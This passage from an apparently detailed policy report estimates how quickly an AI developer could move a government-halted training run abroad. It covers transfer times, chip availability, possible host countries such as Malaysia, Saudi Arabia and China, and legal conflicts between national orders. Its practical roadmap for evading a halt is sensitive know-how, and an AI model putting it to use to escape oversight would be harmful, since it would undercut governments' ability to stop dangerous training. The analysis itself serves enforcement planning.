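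A developer that owns a cluster and only has to clear other work off it can obtain capacity in hours or days. Renting a large cluster probably takes between two weeks and three months, most of it spent finding enough connected chips and agreeing a contract. Buying chips takes longer. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports a Taiwanese newspaper's figures, from unnamed supply-chain sources, of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of Nvidia's B300 chip and 14 to 26 weeks for the related GB300. Orders for South-East Asia may take longer still, because Nvidia has told partners there of a temporary suspension of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

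Engineers then have to get thousands of chips working together, which means adapting the training software to a new network and finding and removing faulty hardware. Developers rarely publish how long this takes. One to three weeks seems plausible if the company already uses that kind of chip, and up to three months if it doesn't.

Most staff would not need to move for a single run. Huxiu describes Chinese companies that first flew engineers to Kuala Lumpur and later used foreign machines remotely. Under a halt order, though, an engineer who logged in from California would be easy to arrest, so the people running the project would have to be abroad. A few dozen people could fly out within days, but moving hundreds, with visas and families, would probably take three months to a year.

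Building a data centre is the slowest stage. Huxiu gives one year for the first 120 megawatts of a site in Inner Mongolia. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were ready about 19 months after the two governments announced it. The American company xAI says it built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building.

| Stage | With preparation | Without preparation | Basis |
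|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights and data | No time | 1 hour to 2 days | Calculated from file sizes |
| Obtaining capacity | Hours to days | 2 weeks to 3 months to rent; 14 to 40 weeks for new chips | Estimate for renting; Stan for deliveries |
| Restoring the software | 1 to 7 days | 1 week to 3 months | Estimate |
| Moving staff | No time | Days for a small team; 3 to 12 months for a company | Estimate |
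| Building a data centre | No time | 12 to 19 months, exceptionally 4 | Huxiu; the Abu Dhabi and Memphis sites |

### How long the run itself takes

Suppose the whole run needs 10^26 operations and the developer has 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second. That is roughly the speed of a B300 running at 40% to 45% of its peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Together the chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes five million seconds, or about 58 days. If it was half finished when the order came, it would need about 29 more days.

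| Chips | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58 days | 19 months | 16 years |
| 5,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 20,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |

These times are somewhat too short for the biggest clusters, which lose more time to failures and to communication between chips. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, though this usually slows it down.

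Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a figure that until recently looked modest for a frontier model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A cluster of 20,000 chips could therefore have trained most of the year's Claude models in under two months each.

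Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 operations. A training run of that size takes six days on 20,000 chips. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so other developers might need more compute for an equally capable model.

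backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, might need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. On 20,000 chips, that would take more than two years, and even 100,000 chips would need almost six months. The guess is rough, but the objection is a good one, because a government is most likely to halt the largest run.

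A frontier developer also needs many chips beyond those used for a single training run, both for experiments that improve the next model and for serving customers. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress.

### Chips outside the United States

In late 2026 a customer could probably have found 20,000 suitable chips abroad, though perhaps not in one place. Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese companies could remotely use computing capacity equal to about a million H100s outside China, three-quarters of it in South-East Asia. The 20,000 chips in the example are equal to about 50,000 H100s, or 5% of that capacity. Huxiu does not explain how the estimate was made, but it is of the same order as the 1.6 million H100s that Epoch AI's data imply were neither in China nor run by American operators.

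Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has grown especially fast. Its data centres' computing load rose from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 in 2025, according to Huxiu. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) reports that customers had contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, up from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023. Twenty thousand B300 chips need 40 to 50 megawatts, including cooling, which is about a twentieth of the 2025 load, though much of Johor's capacity serves other purposes.

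Some spare data centre capacity in Asia came onto the market in November. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) explains that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in South-East Asian data centres. The US rule on remote access made it harder to rent to them. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), Ronit Jain, who runs the New York startup Liquid Compute, said Asian operators were trying to sell the spare capacity to American customers. The rule against Chinese developers may therefore have made it easier for American developers to rent machines abroad.

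Jain is building an exchange for this kind of capacity and named no buyers or sellers, so it is hard to know how much was available. Judging by prices, the surplus was probably small. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, 7% less than a month earlier but 58% more than a year before. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $200 million whether the developer used 5,000 chips or 20,000, since fewer chips would run for longer. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it would need a bank willing to make the payment.

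Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. Most of the other chips are already in use, though, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that demand for running models is growing much faster than supply. A developer that needed a large block of chips at short notice might have to outbid the customers already using them.

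Very large single sites are much rarer abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would put Horinger about 27 months behind. The site could still train a model like most of the Claude models of 2026, but it could not keep pace with the biggest American sites.

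### What sets the pace of each move

For a developer with its own cluster in Malaysia, the main delay would be restoring the software. Engineers could restart the run within days if they had already tested the training code there, and within about three weeks if they had not. With 20,000 B300s, the half-finished run would end four to eight weeks after the order, but with only 2,000, the remaining half would take more than nine months.

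A developer that rents would mainly have to wait for capacity. A reasonable guess is that finding and preparing a cluster of this size would take one to three months. A customer whose government had just ordered it to stop would probably need longer, because the provider would want to know whether it would face sanctions or lose access to future chips by serving that customer.

If the developer hands its weights to someone else, the pace depends on what the recipient already has. Another AI company with a suitable cluster might start within two or three months, once its engineers had learned how the model and code work. Recipients without chips would have to rent or order them first, so the 37-minute transfer would help them very little.

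Moving the whole company is slowest because it requires new buildings as well as relocating people. Lawyers can register a foreign company within days, but building the first large data centre would probably take 12 to 19 months, unless the company found an existing one. Staff could move during construction, as long as the company kept enough money to pay them.

### Chinese developers' training abroad

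Chinese developers provide the closest thing to a natural experiment. US chip controls gave them a strong reason to train abroad, and several reportedly did.

The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to train AI models there on Nvidia chips and then take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking the report that June, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Huxiu reported that the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers and that colleagues in China had begun preparing eight weeks before the flight.

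Three hundred servers would normally hold about 2,400 chips. If these were H100s, they could complete 10^25 operations in four months but would need more than three years for 10^26. The case therefore shows that a small team can start work abroad within a couple of months, at a scale well below the largest runs.

Bigger companies followed. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia, according to two unnamed people cited in OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Offshore training had increased steadily since April, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. If that is right, large developers moved a significant amount of training abroad within about seven months, mostly into data centres that other companies had already built. By August 2026, unnamed industry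 sources had told Caijing that many Chinese companies trained their models abroad and ran the finished versions at home.

Some of the evidence about Moonshot comes from Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, who wrote in July 2026 that the company "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Stan 2026, *White House*). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Kratsios wrote only "likely", so his statement does not establish how much of Kimi K3's training, if any, took place in Thailand.

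Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia in November, the same week Washington announced the remote access rule, according to unnamed sources cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At that month's rental prices, $150 million would have paid for about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, enough for a serious model. The actual price and contract length are not public.

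Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign computing capacity, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They also said that Zhipu could release its next flagship model months late. One of them partly blamed American developers' success in stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, so chips are not the whole explanation. If Moonshot is right, losing its foreign capacity would at least halve the pace of its major releases but not stop them.

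None of these companies was publicly known to be defying an order from its own government to stop training. They could pay their bills through banks at home, and their engineers could work from Beijing without fear of arrest. Renting foreign chips was also mostly legal under US law at the time, as Caijing notes. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Moonshot got round Chinese import controls. The company may therefore have broken some Chinese rules, but those rules concerned buying chips.

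An American developer under a halt order would find it much harder to train abroad than the Chinese companies did. It would be leaving the country with the most AI chips, whereas they were going where the chips were better. Its staff and suppliers would also risk prosecution at home. The Chinese cases are good evidence that the technical work of training abroad takes weeks or months, but they do little to show that a developer could do it against its own government's wishes.

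### Preparing before an order

Companies often see a restriction coming. On 12 November 2026, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* carried a Reuters report that Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity because they feared tighter US rules. The report cited three unnamed people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot had also been looking in Europe, mainly for machines to run its models, though it asked about training clusters too.

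The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its rule four days after the Reuters report. The companies had been right about the danger, but those still negotiating had too little time. Moonshot's Indonesian deal shows that reserving chips helps only if they are available before the government acts.

A 90-day grace period, like the one the rule gives existing arrangements, would defeat the purpose of a halt order, because the 58-day run in the example would finish a month before the period ended.

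A government considering a halt therefore has reason to watch what its developers prepare abroad, especially large clusters that could take over a training run started at home. It also has reason to enforce an order very soon after announcing it. Months of public debate over whether to halt a project would give the developer time to prepare to move it, and much of that preparation would look like normal expansion.

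### Continuing at all and staying at the frontier

A developer that already had a suitable cluster and saved copies abroad could probably continue within two days to three weeks of the order. If it had to rent a cluster, one to three months is more likely. If it had to buy chips for an existing building, delivery times suggest four to eleven months, including installation, and only if suppliers were still willing to sell. The run would then take a few days to several months to finish, depending on its size and the number of chips.

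Staying at the frontier would take far longer, because the frontier keeps moving. If the record for a single site continues to double every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in the 18 months that a company might need to build its first large data centre. xAI could buy American chips freely and still took about 19 months from its public launch in July 2023 to release a model near the frontier, which gives a rough lower limit. A relocated company would start with better models and more experienced staff, but would face a hostile home government.

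A company that can keep buying the best chips can reasonably expect to get back to the frontier in eighteen months to three years. If the US government cuts off the supply, the company will probably not get back until another country can make competitive chips in quantity. The main exception is a project whose unfinished model is good enough to speed up work on its successors.

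## Countries that might shelter a relocated project

Many governments want AI data centres, but far fewer would want to become a compute haven, a country that protects a project another country has ordered to stop. No government has publicly offered to become one, so there is very little evidence about whether any would defy a halt order, although there is plenty about how governments compete for ordinary investment.

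### What governments offer

In its February 2026 budget, India made one of the most generous tax offers. Foreign companies that sell cloud services around the world from Indian data centres would pay no Indian tax on that income until 2047, as long as they served Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Malaysia is developing a special economic zone in Johor with Singapore. Companies in favoured industries there, including parts of the AI supply chain, can pay 5% corporate tax for up to 15 years instead of the usual 24%.

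Other governments compete on speed. Britain promises quicker planning decisions and grid connections in its AI Growth Zones, and France had chosen 35 sites for data centres by February 2025. Cheap electricity may matter more. According to Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its big British infrastructure project, in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation.

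Saudi Arabia also offered AI companies capital in September 2026, along with computing capacity and market access, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). The Saudi communications ministry, MCIT (2026), put the country's data centre capacity at more than 440 megawatts, up from less than 80. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need about a tenth of the 440 megawatts, though other customers presumably use much of that capacity already.

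These are offers to companies in good standing at home, and the big American cloud providers are best suited to accept them. Each American operator that accepts gives the US government another company in the host country that it can instruct. If India's tax holiday works as intended, the US government could gain influence over computing in India.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law looks more like an offer of shelter, because it would let foreign governments and companies use data centres in the kingdom under foreign law. The Saudi communications regulator published it in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) explains "data embassies", which are data centres where another country's laws apply instead of the host's. The draft mentions AI only in its title.

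Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law describes three types of hub. The table draws on Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

| Type of hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government (the "guest country"), for its own use | The guest country's | An agreement between the two governments |
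| Extended | A private operator, for itself or its subscribers | The guest country's | Saudi agreements with both the guest country and the operator |
| Virtual | A Saudi-based provider, for its customers | That of the foreign state where the customer is based | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state |

If the developer in the worked case moved its run to an extended hub with the United States as guest country, US law would apply there with Saudi consent. The US government would therefore not face the territorial objection that Malaysia could raise. In a virtual hub, an American court could issue binding orders about an American customer's data, and CMS expects Saudi authorities to help enforce them. Because that wording refers to data, it fits an order to hand over the saved weights better than an order to stop computing, a limit the CLOUD Act shares. Even so, the US government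 would have a stronger legal position in such a hub than it has in Malaysia.

The Saudi law could also weaken a halt order if the developer came under a different country's law. A company that had reincorporated elsewhere might seek a hub governed by the law of its new home country. A government that wanted the model for itself might run the project in a private hub, where its staff would have privileges like those of diplomats. But the project would then need both the guest country and Saudi Arabia to agree.

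Saudi ministers could end any arrangement on grounds of the kingdom's security or sovereignty. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the law would still apply for at least 120 days afterwards to give customers time to move their data. That is more than twice as long as the 58-day run in the earlier example. Saudi authorities could act sooner in a virtual hub because, CMS notes, they could intervene there at any time against a threat to national interests.

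Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The summary of recent Saudi AI policies in DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) does not include it.

The Saudi government may need the law less now. In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders had seen it as a way to obtain American chips then under export controls. Nvidia agreed to send Saudi Arabia 18,000 chips anyway, the first of several hundred thousand planned over five years. While it waits for most of those chips, the Saudi government has a good reason not to shelter a project that Washington wants stopped.

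### Britain's approach to Anthropic

British officials tried to persuade Anthropic to expand in the UK after its dispute with the Pentagon. A week after President Trump attacked the company in late February 2026, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to invite it to the city. By April, officials at the science and technology department had drawn up proposals for a bigger London office and a dual stock listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The prime minister's office supported the proposals, and officials planned to present them to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May.

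About a week after the proposals became public, Anthropic announced a London office with room for 800 people, four times its staff there at the time. Quinn credits the government's efforts, but the timing is weak evidence for that, since a company would normally need more than a week to arrange an office that big. OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, announced a 544-person London office in the same week. Both companies probably wanted British researchers and customers regardless of the government's efforts.

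The officials most wanted a dual listing, and they don't seem to have got it. Anthropic chose the Nasdaq exchange in New York and used an investment platform to reach British investors, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. It raised $81 billion in November (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026).

A commercial deal could matter more for a halt order. *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the British infrastructure company Nscale was in talks in October over a second $45 billion computing deal with Anthropic. There is no sign that the government's approach led to the talks. But if a British company operated that much of Anthropic's computing capacity, Washington could not instruct the operator as directly as it can Amazon or Google.

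Neither British proposal would have protected Anthropic from an American order. Under the June order, a larger London office would only have increased the number of foreign employees locked out of the two models. Austria's request that the EU explore hosting the company was closer to an offer of shelter, because it was made after that order.

### What a host gains and loses

A country that shelters a project might gain investment, skilled staff, prestige and perhaps early use of a powerful model, but it might lose chip deliveries, American military support and access to the US market. It would also be exposed to whatever danger led the home state to order the halt.

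As an example with invented numbers, suppose Malaysian officials think the project is worth $10 billion to their country and that American retaliation would cost it $30 billion. If they ignore any danger from the model, they should shelter the project only if they put the chance of retaliation below one in three. Now suppose they also believe the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost Malaysia $500 billion. That expected loss of $5 billion halves the project's value to them, so they should shelter it only if they put the chance of retaliation below one in six.

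Good evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for a threat. But this holds only if the project stops when Malaysia refuses. If Malaysian officials expect Indonesia to take it instead, Malaysia faces much the same danger either way and might as well have the investment. They are then back to one in three. A home state would do well to approach every plausible host at the same time, so that none assumes another will say yes.

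Sanctions on the project would also likely shrink the $10 billion, because the host may have to pay the project's bills. The host might not get the model either, unless it insisted on a copy or seized one.

Delaying a response to a US request is a much more plausible way for a host country to shelter a project than refusing it. Malaysian officials could ask Washington for its evidence, open a review and promise an answer in two months. With a large enough cluster, the half-finished run in the worked case could be over by then. The US government would find it hard to justify punishing a friendly country for taking that long over a legal request.

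### An ally, a Gulf state, China and a small state

These incentives differ a great deal between countries.

| Host | Means to finish a large run | What it could lose | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ally, such as Britain | Some, with costly power | Defence and intelligence ties, chips, trade | The host enforces the order itself |
| Gulf state | Growing fast, with American chips and partners | Later chip deliveries and military protection | The host trades the project for something it wants more |
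| China | Substantial, despite chip controls | Trade, but few chips or security ties | The state takes control of the model |
| Small state | Little, unless a large data centre is already there | Banking, aid and market access | The host cannot resist pressure |

Britain is very unlikely to shelter a relocated project. It leases the missiles for its nuclear submarines from the United States, and no single AI company is worth risking that relationship. British officials might still doubt that a particular model was dangerous, and their AI Security Institute could examine the evidence. If they disagreed with the United States, they would more probably ask for time or better evidence than offer the project protection.

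The Gulf states have more money to offer, and fewer people there need to agree. But they depend on the United States for arms and chips. They will depend less on chip deliveries as more chips arrive, although they will still need replacements and military protection. A Gulf government might also shelter a project for a few weeks as leverage, then give it up in exchange for more chips.

China would lose the least by defying an American order, since it is already subject to chip controls and does not rely on the United States for its defence. It also has enough chips to finish the training run many times over. But Chinese officials would want the company's model weights and its engineers' knowledge, and would have little use for an independent American company. They can apply pressure of the kind they used on the founders of Manus, who were banned from travelling. The developer would probably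 lose control of its model, and its American staff could never safely go home. China therefore seems more likely to obtain a copy of the weights or recruit a few engineers than to take in a whole company. Chinese officials might also refuse to shelter the project if they believed the danger was real.

A small state with spare electricity and a large working data centre could host a single run. A state without them would have to import chips, generators and engineers while a much larger country tried to stop the deliveries. A company tried something similar on a far smaller scale in 2000.

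### HavenCo on Sealand

Sealand is a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality, which Britain does not recognise. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs launched HavenCo there to store data that other countries' laws forbade. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how HavenCo failed.

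HavenCo's founders had hoped for revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year, but they found only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. The cable to England was late, and the company providing service through it later went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. HavenCo instead used a satellite link that carried 128,000 bits a second. Copying the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 at that speed would take about five and a half years. Satellite links are much faster now, but powering 20,000 modern chips on a 120-by-50-foot platform would still be very hard.

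Customers also needed more than a permissive legal system. Gambling sites had to incorporate in the countries where they took payments, and they then typically rented servers there too. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc." An AI developer that had to pay for staff, spare parts and electricity would depend on banks even more.

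In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from Sealand. The Bates family turned him down because they feared that the United States would press Britain to put pressure on them, and they wanted other countries to accept Sealand as a responsible state. The distant threat of foreign pressure was enough to stop the project without any government raiding the platform.

HavenCo's failure is weak evidence about larger hosts. It was badly run, it cost roughly ten times as much as hosting on land, and most potential customers could use a server in another country instead. A frontier developer under a halt order would have fewer alternatives and could pay far more. A larger host such as Saudi Arabia also has its own power stations, banks and army.

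The end of HavenCo's story applies to large hosts too. In its business plan, HavenCo had dismissed the risk that Sealand would break its contract, because the company would be occupying the platform. In late 2002 Lackey handed over control of the servers under an agreement to restructure the business. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept the computers, though Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this. Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much, since Sealand had no independent institutions to make its rulers keep their promises. A developer sheltering from an American order would have the same problem with a much more valuable asset. If its host decided to keep the model, the developer could hardly ask an American court for help.

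## Developers under conflicting national orders

A company faces a true conflict when obeying one state means breaking another's law. Most clashes between governments don't create one, because one state forbids what the other merely allows. In the worked case, Malaysian officials approved the data centre, but no Malaysian law requires the developer to train a model there. The developer can therefore obey the American order to stop the run without breaking Malaysian law, even if Malaysia's government resents the order.

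In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court used a narrow definition of conflict, under which two countries' laws truly conflict only if a company cannot obey both. The London reinsurers in the case could obey American competition law without breaking British law, so the majority found no true conflict. Four justices thought this definition ignored Britain's interest in regulating its own insurance market.

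A host state can require a company to do what its law had previously only allowed, as French judges did in 1965. The US Treasury had told the Fruehauf Corporation to make its French subsidiary drop a contract for truck trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and the court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary for three months and carry out the contract. The Treasury then gave up, because the American parent no longer controlled the subsidiary. Three months would be more than enough time to complete the 58-day training run in the earlier example.

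### Orders to stop, delete or hand over

Suppose the US government orders a developer to switch off a finished model everywhere, while British law requires the developer to keep serving hospitals. If the hospitals have only a contract, the developer can break it and pay damages. A British statute or injunction would create a true conflict. That conflict might be resolved if the hospitals accepted an older model, or if the US government exempted them, as it exempted some trusted partners two weeks into the June 2026 suspension. An order that only stopped training would cause no conflict, since the hospitals could keep using their existing model.

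Orders to delete and to preserve can also conflict. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had built from users' pictures. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, although European law gives people a right to have personal data erased. Similarly, one state might want a dangerous model's weights destroyed while a court elsewhere wanted them as evidence. Deletion is irreversible, so a judge would have good reason to preserve the weights until hearing both sides. Keeping one sealed copy in official custody and deleting the rest would meet most of both states' needs, unless the first government feared theft.

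If two states each order the developer to hand over control, it cannot obey both, because only one state can hold a majority of the shares or operate a given cluster. The developer could give each government a copy of the weights, but that would defeat an order meant to contain the model.

### How courts treat a conflict

Courts may give weight to another country's laws and interests out of respect, a practice called comity. Comity can lead a judge to narrow an order, postpone it or dismiss a case. American courts also recognise a defence of foreign compulsion, which can excuse conduct that another government required on its own territory.

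A case about Chinese vitamin C exporters shows what a developer would have to prove. American buyers accused the exporters of fixing prices, and China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required them to do so. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that judges owe such a statement respectful consideration but need not accept it. In 2021 a federal appeals court agreed with the ministry's reading of Chinese law and, on comity grounds, threw out a judgment of about $147 million. By that standard, a Malaysian minister's encouragement would not excuse the developer. The developer would need a binding Malaysian order, preferably one it had not asked for. Even that order would not excuse instructions sent from California.

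The best-known balancing test comes from *Aérospatiale* (1987), a dispute over evidence about the 1980 crash of a French-made light aircraft in Iowa. The manufacturers argued that a French statute forbade them to send documents to an American court. The Supreme Court ruled that American judges could still order them to. Judges should weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information came from the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and how far each country's important interests would suffer.

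American judges have usually ordered the company to produce the evidence, partly because they doubted that the foreign state would punish it. In the best-known French prosecution, a lawyer was fined €10,000 in 2007. A request for the Malaysian cluster's usage logs would do well under the test, since it is specific and officials may have no other way to see what the machines did. *Aérospatiale* does not govern an order to stop computing, although a judge would probably consider similar interests.

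### Laws that forbid compliance

A blocking statute deliberately creates a true conflict by forbidding companies to comply with specified foreign measures. The EU adopted its statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It bars EU companies, including American-owned subsidiaries incorporated there, from complying with the US laws listed in its annex. A company that would suffer serious harm by not complying can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

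*Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021) shows how the statute works. In November 2018, days after the United States reimposed sanctions on an Iranian bank, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's Hamburg branch. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice held that the statute's ban on obeying the listed US sanctions applies even if no American official has contacted the company. A company may cancel a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying those sanctions, it must prove otherwise. If it cannot, a court can annul the cancellation, unless doing so would cause the company disproportionate losses.

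The statute has not kept European business in Iran. Total, the French oil company, abandoned a large Iranian gas project within weeks of the 2018 update to the annex. The statute would also offer no protection against a halt order at first, because the annex covers neither halt orders nor the US export rules. The Commission can add laws to the annex, but the 2018 update took two months to come into force. Until an addition took effect, the European cloud provider in the worked case could cut the developer off without breaking the statute.

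China's rules are broader and tougher. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) explains that a 2021 law forbids anyone to help enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. In April 2026 the government added regulations against foreign "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, when judging a measure, officials consider, among other things, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct. Anyone who implements a measure they have identified as improper risks frozen assets, trade bans, fines and a place on a "Malicious Entity List". On 2 May the commerce ministry used older rules to forbid compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners.

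The first lawsuit under the 2021 law shows why holding an asset matters. A foreign shipowner refused to pay a Chinese engineering company the last $11.86 million for work on a vessel because the United States had just sanctioned the company. A court in Nanjing seized the ship. The owner still needed American permission to pay, so it obtained a licence, gave the court a $1.4 million guarantee, and settled within 39 days of the lawsuit. Orrick infers that such suits mainly serve to recover money from private companies caught between two governments.

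A Chinese AI developer could try the same against an American cloud company that cut it off under the US remote access rule of November 2026. The threat would be serious only if the company had data centres or large sales in China. An American developer would gain little from these rules unless it had a Chinese subsidiary or partner that could invoke them.

### How Nexperia split in two

Since October 2025, one part of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, has been under Dutch orders, while another has been beyond their reach. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

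The dispute began with American export controls. The US government put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 and later prepared a rule that would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In June 2025 American officials indicated to the Dutch foreign ministry that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption.

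The American rule came out on 30 September. The same day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The order barred Nexperia and 30 entities around the world from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*.

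The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the order to improper transfers of money, technology and knowledge abroad by the chief executive. Orrick thinks the order stemmed from the American controls. Both explanations could be right. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* cites indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions, which would have given Dutch officials a reason to act.

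On 7 October the court's Enterprise Chamber, which hears company disputes, suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia with an administrator. China had responded to the minister's order by barring Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting certain products. Honda cut production in Canada because it was short of chips, according to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, chip exports from China resumed and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. On 19 November Karremans suspended the Dutch order.

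The court's measures remained in force, and the company was still divided. The Chinese subsidiaries had stopped following instructions from the Dutch headquarters that October. They had depended on silicon wafers from Europe, but Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that they later claimed to have enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026. In August 2026 Nexperia (2026) acknowledged that it had "no control" over the Chinese subsidiaries.

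Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan, China, in May 2026, claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). It also asked the court to order Nexperia to get the Dutch measures lifted or, failing that, to hand over its businesses for nothing. In August, the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in Chinese subsidiaries.

In November, the courts began issuing orders about each other's cases. On the 2nd, the Dongguan court issued a ruling that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property. The same day, a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese company from using a Chinese judgment inside the EU to limit Nexperia's intellectual property rights, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports.

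On the 11th, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims within seven days and not to use the Dongguan ruling. Most breaches would carry a penalty of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to a Wingtech filing described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech announced an appeal and replied that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China and that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's measures may be liable there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

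Wingtech could probably obey the Dutch court, since no Chinese order is known to require it to keep suing. Nexperia's managers may be closer to facing conflicting orders if the Dutch officials in charge want to sell something that the Dongguan court has told the company to keep. The dispute has badly hurt both companies. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and Nexperia puts its own losses at $2 billion. According to Wingtech, the court-appointed officials have proposed making the split permanent, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese companies. The officials deny seeking a permanent split.

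### A developer with laboratories in two countries

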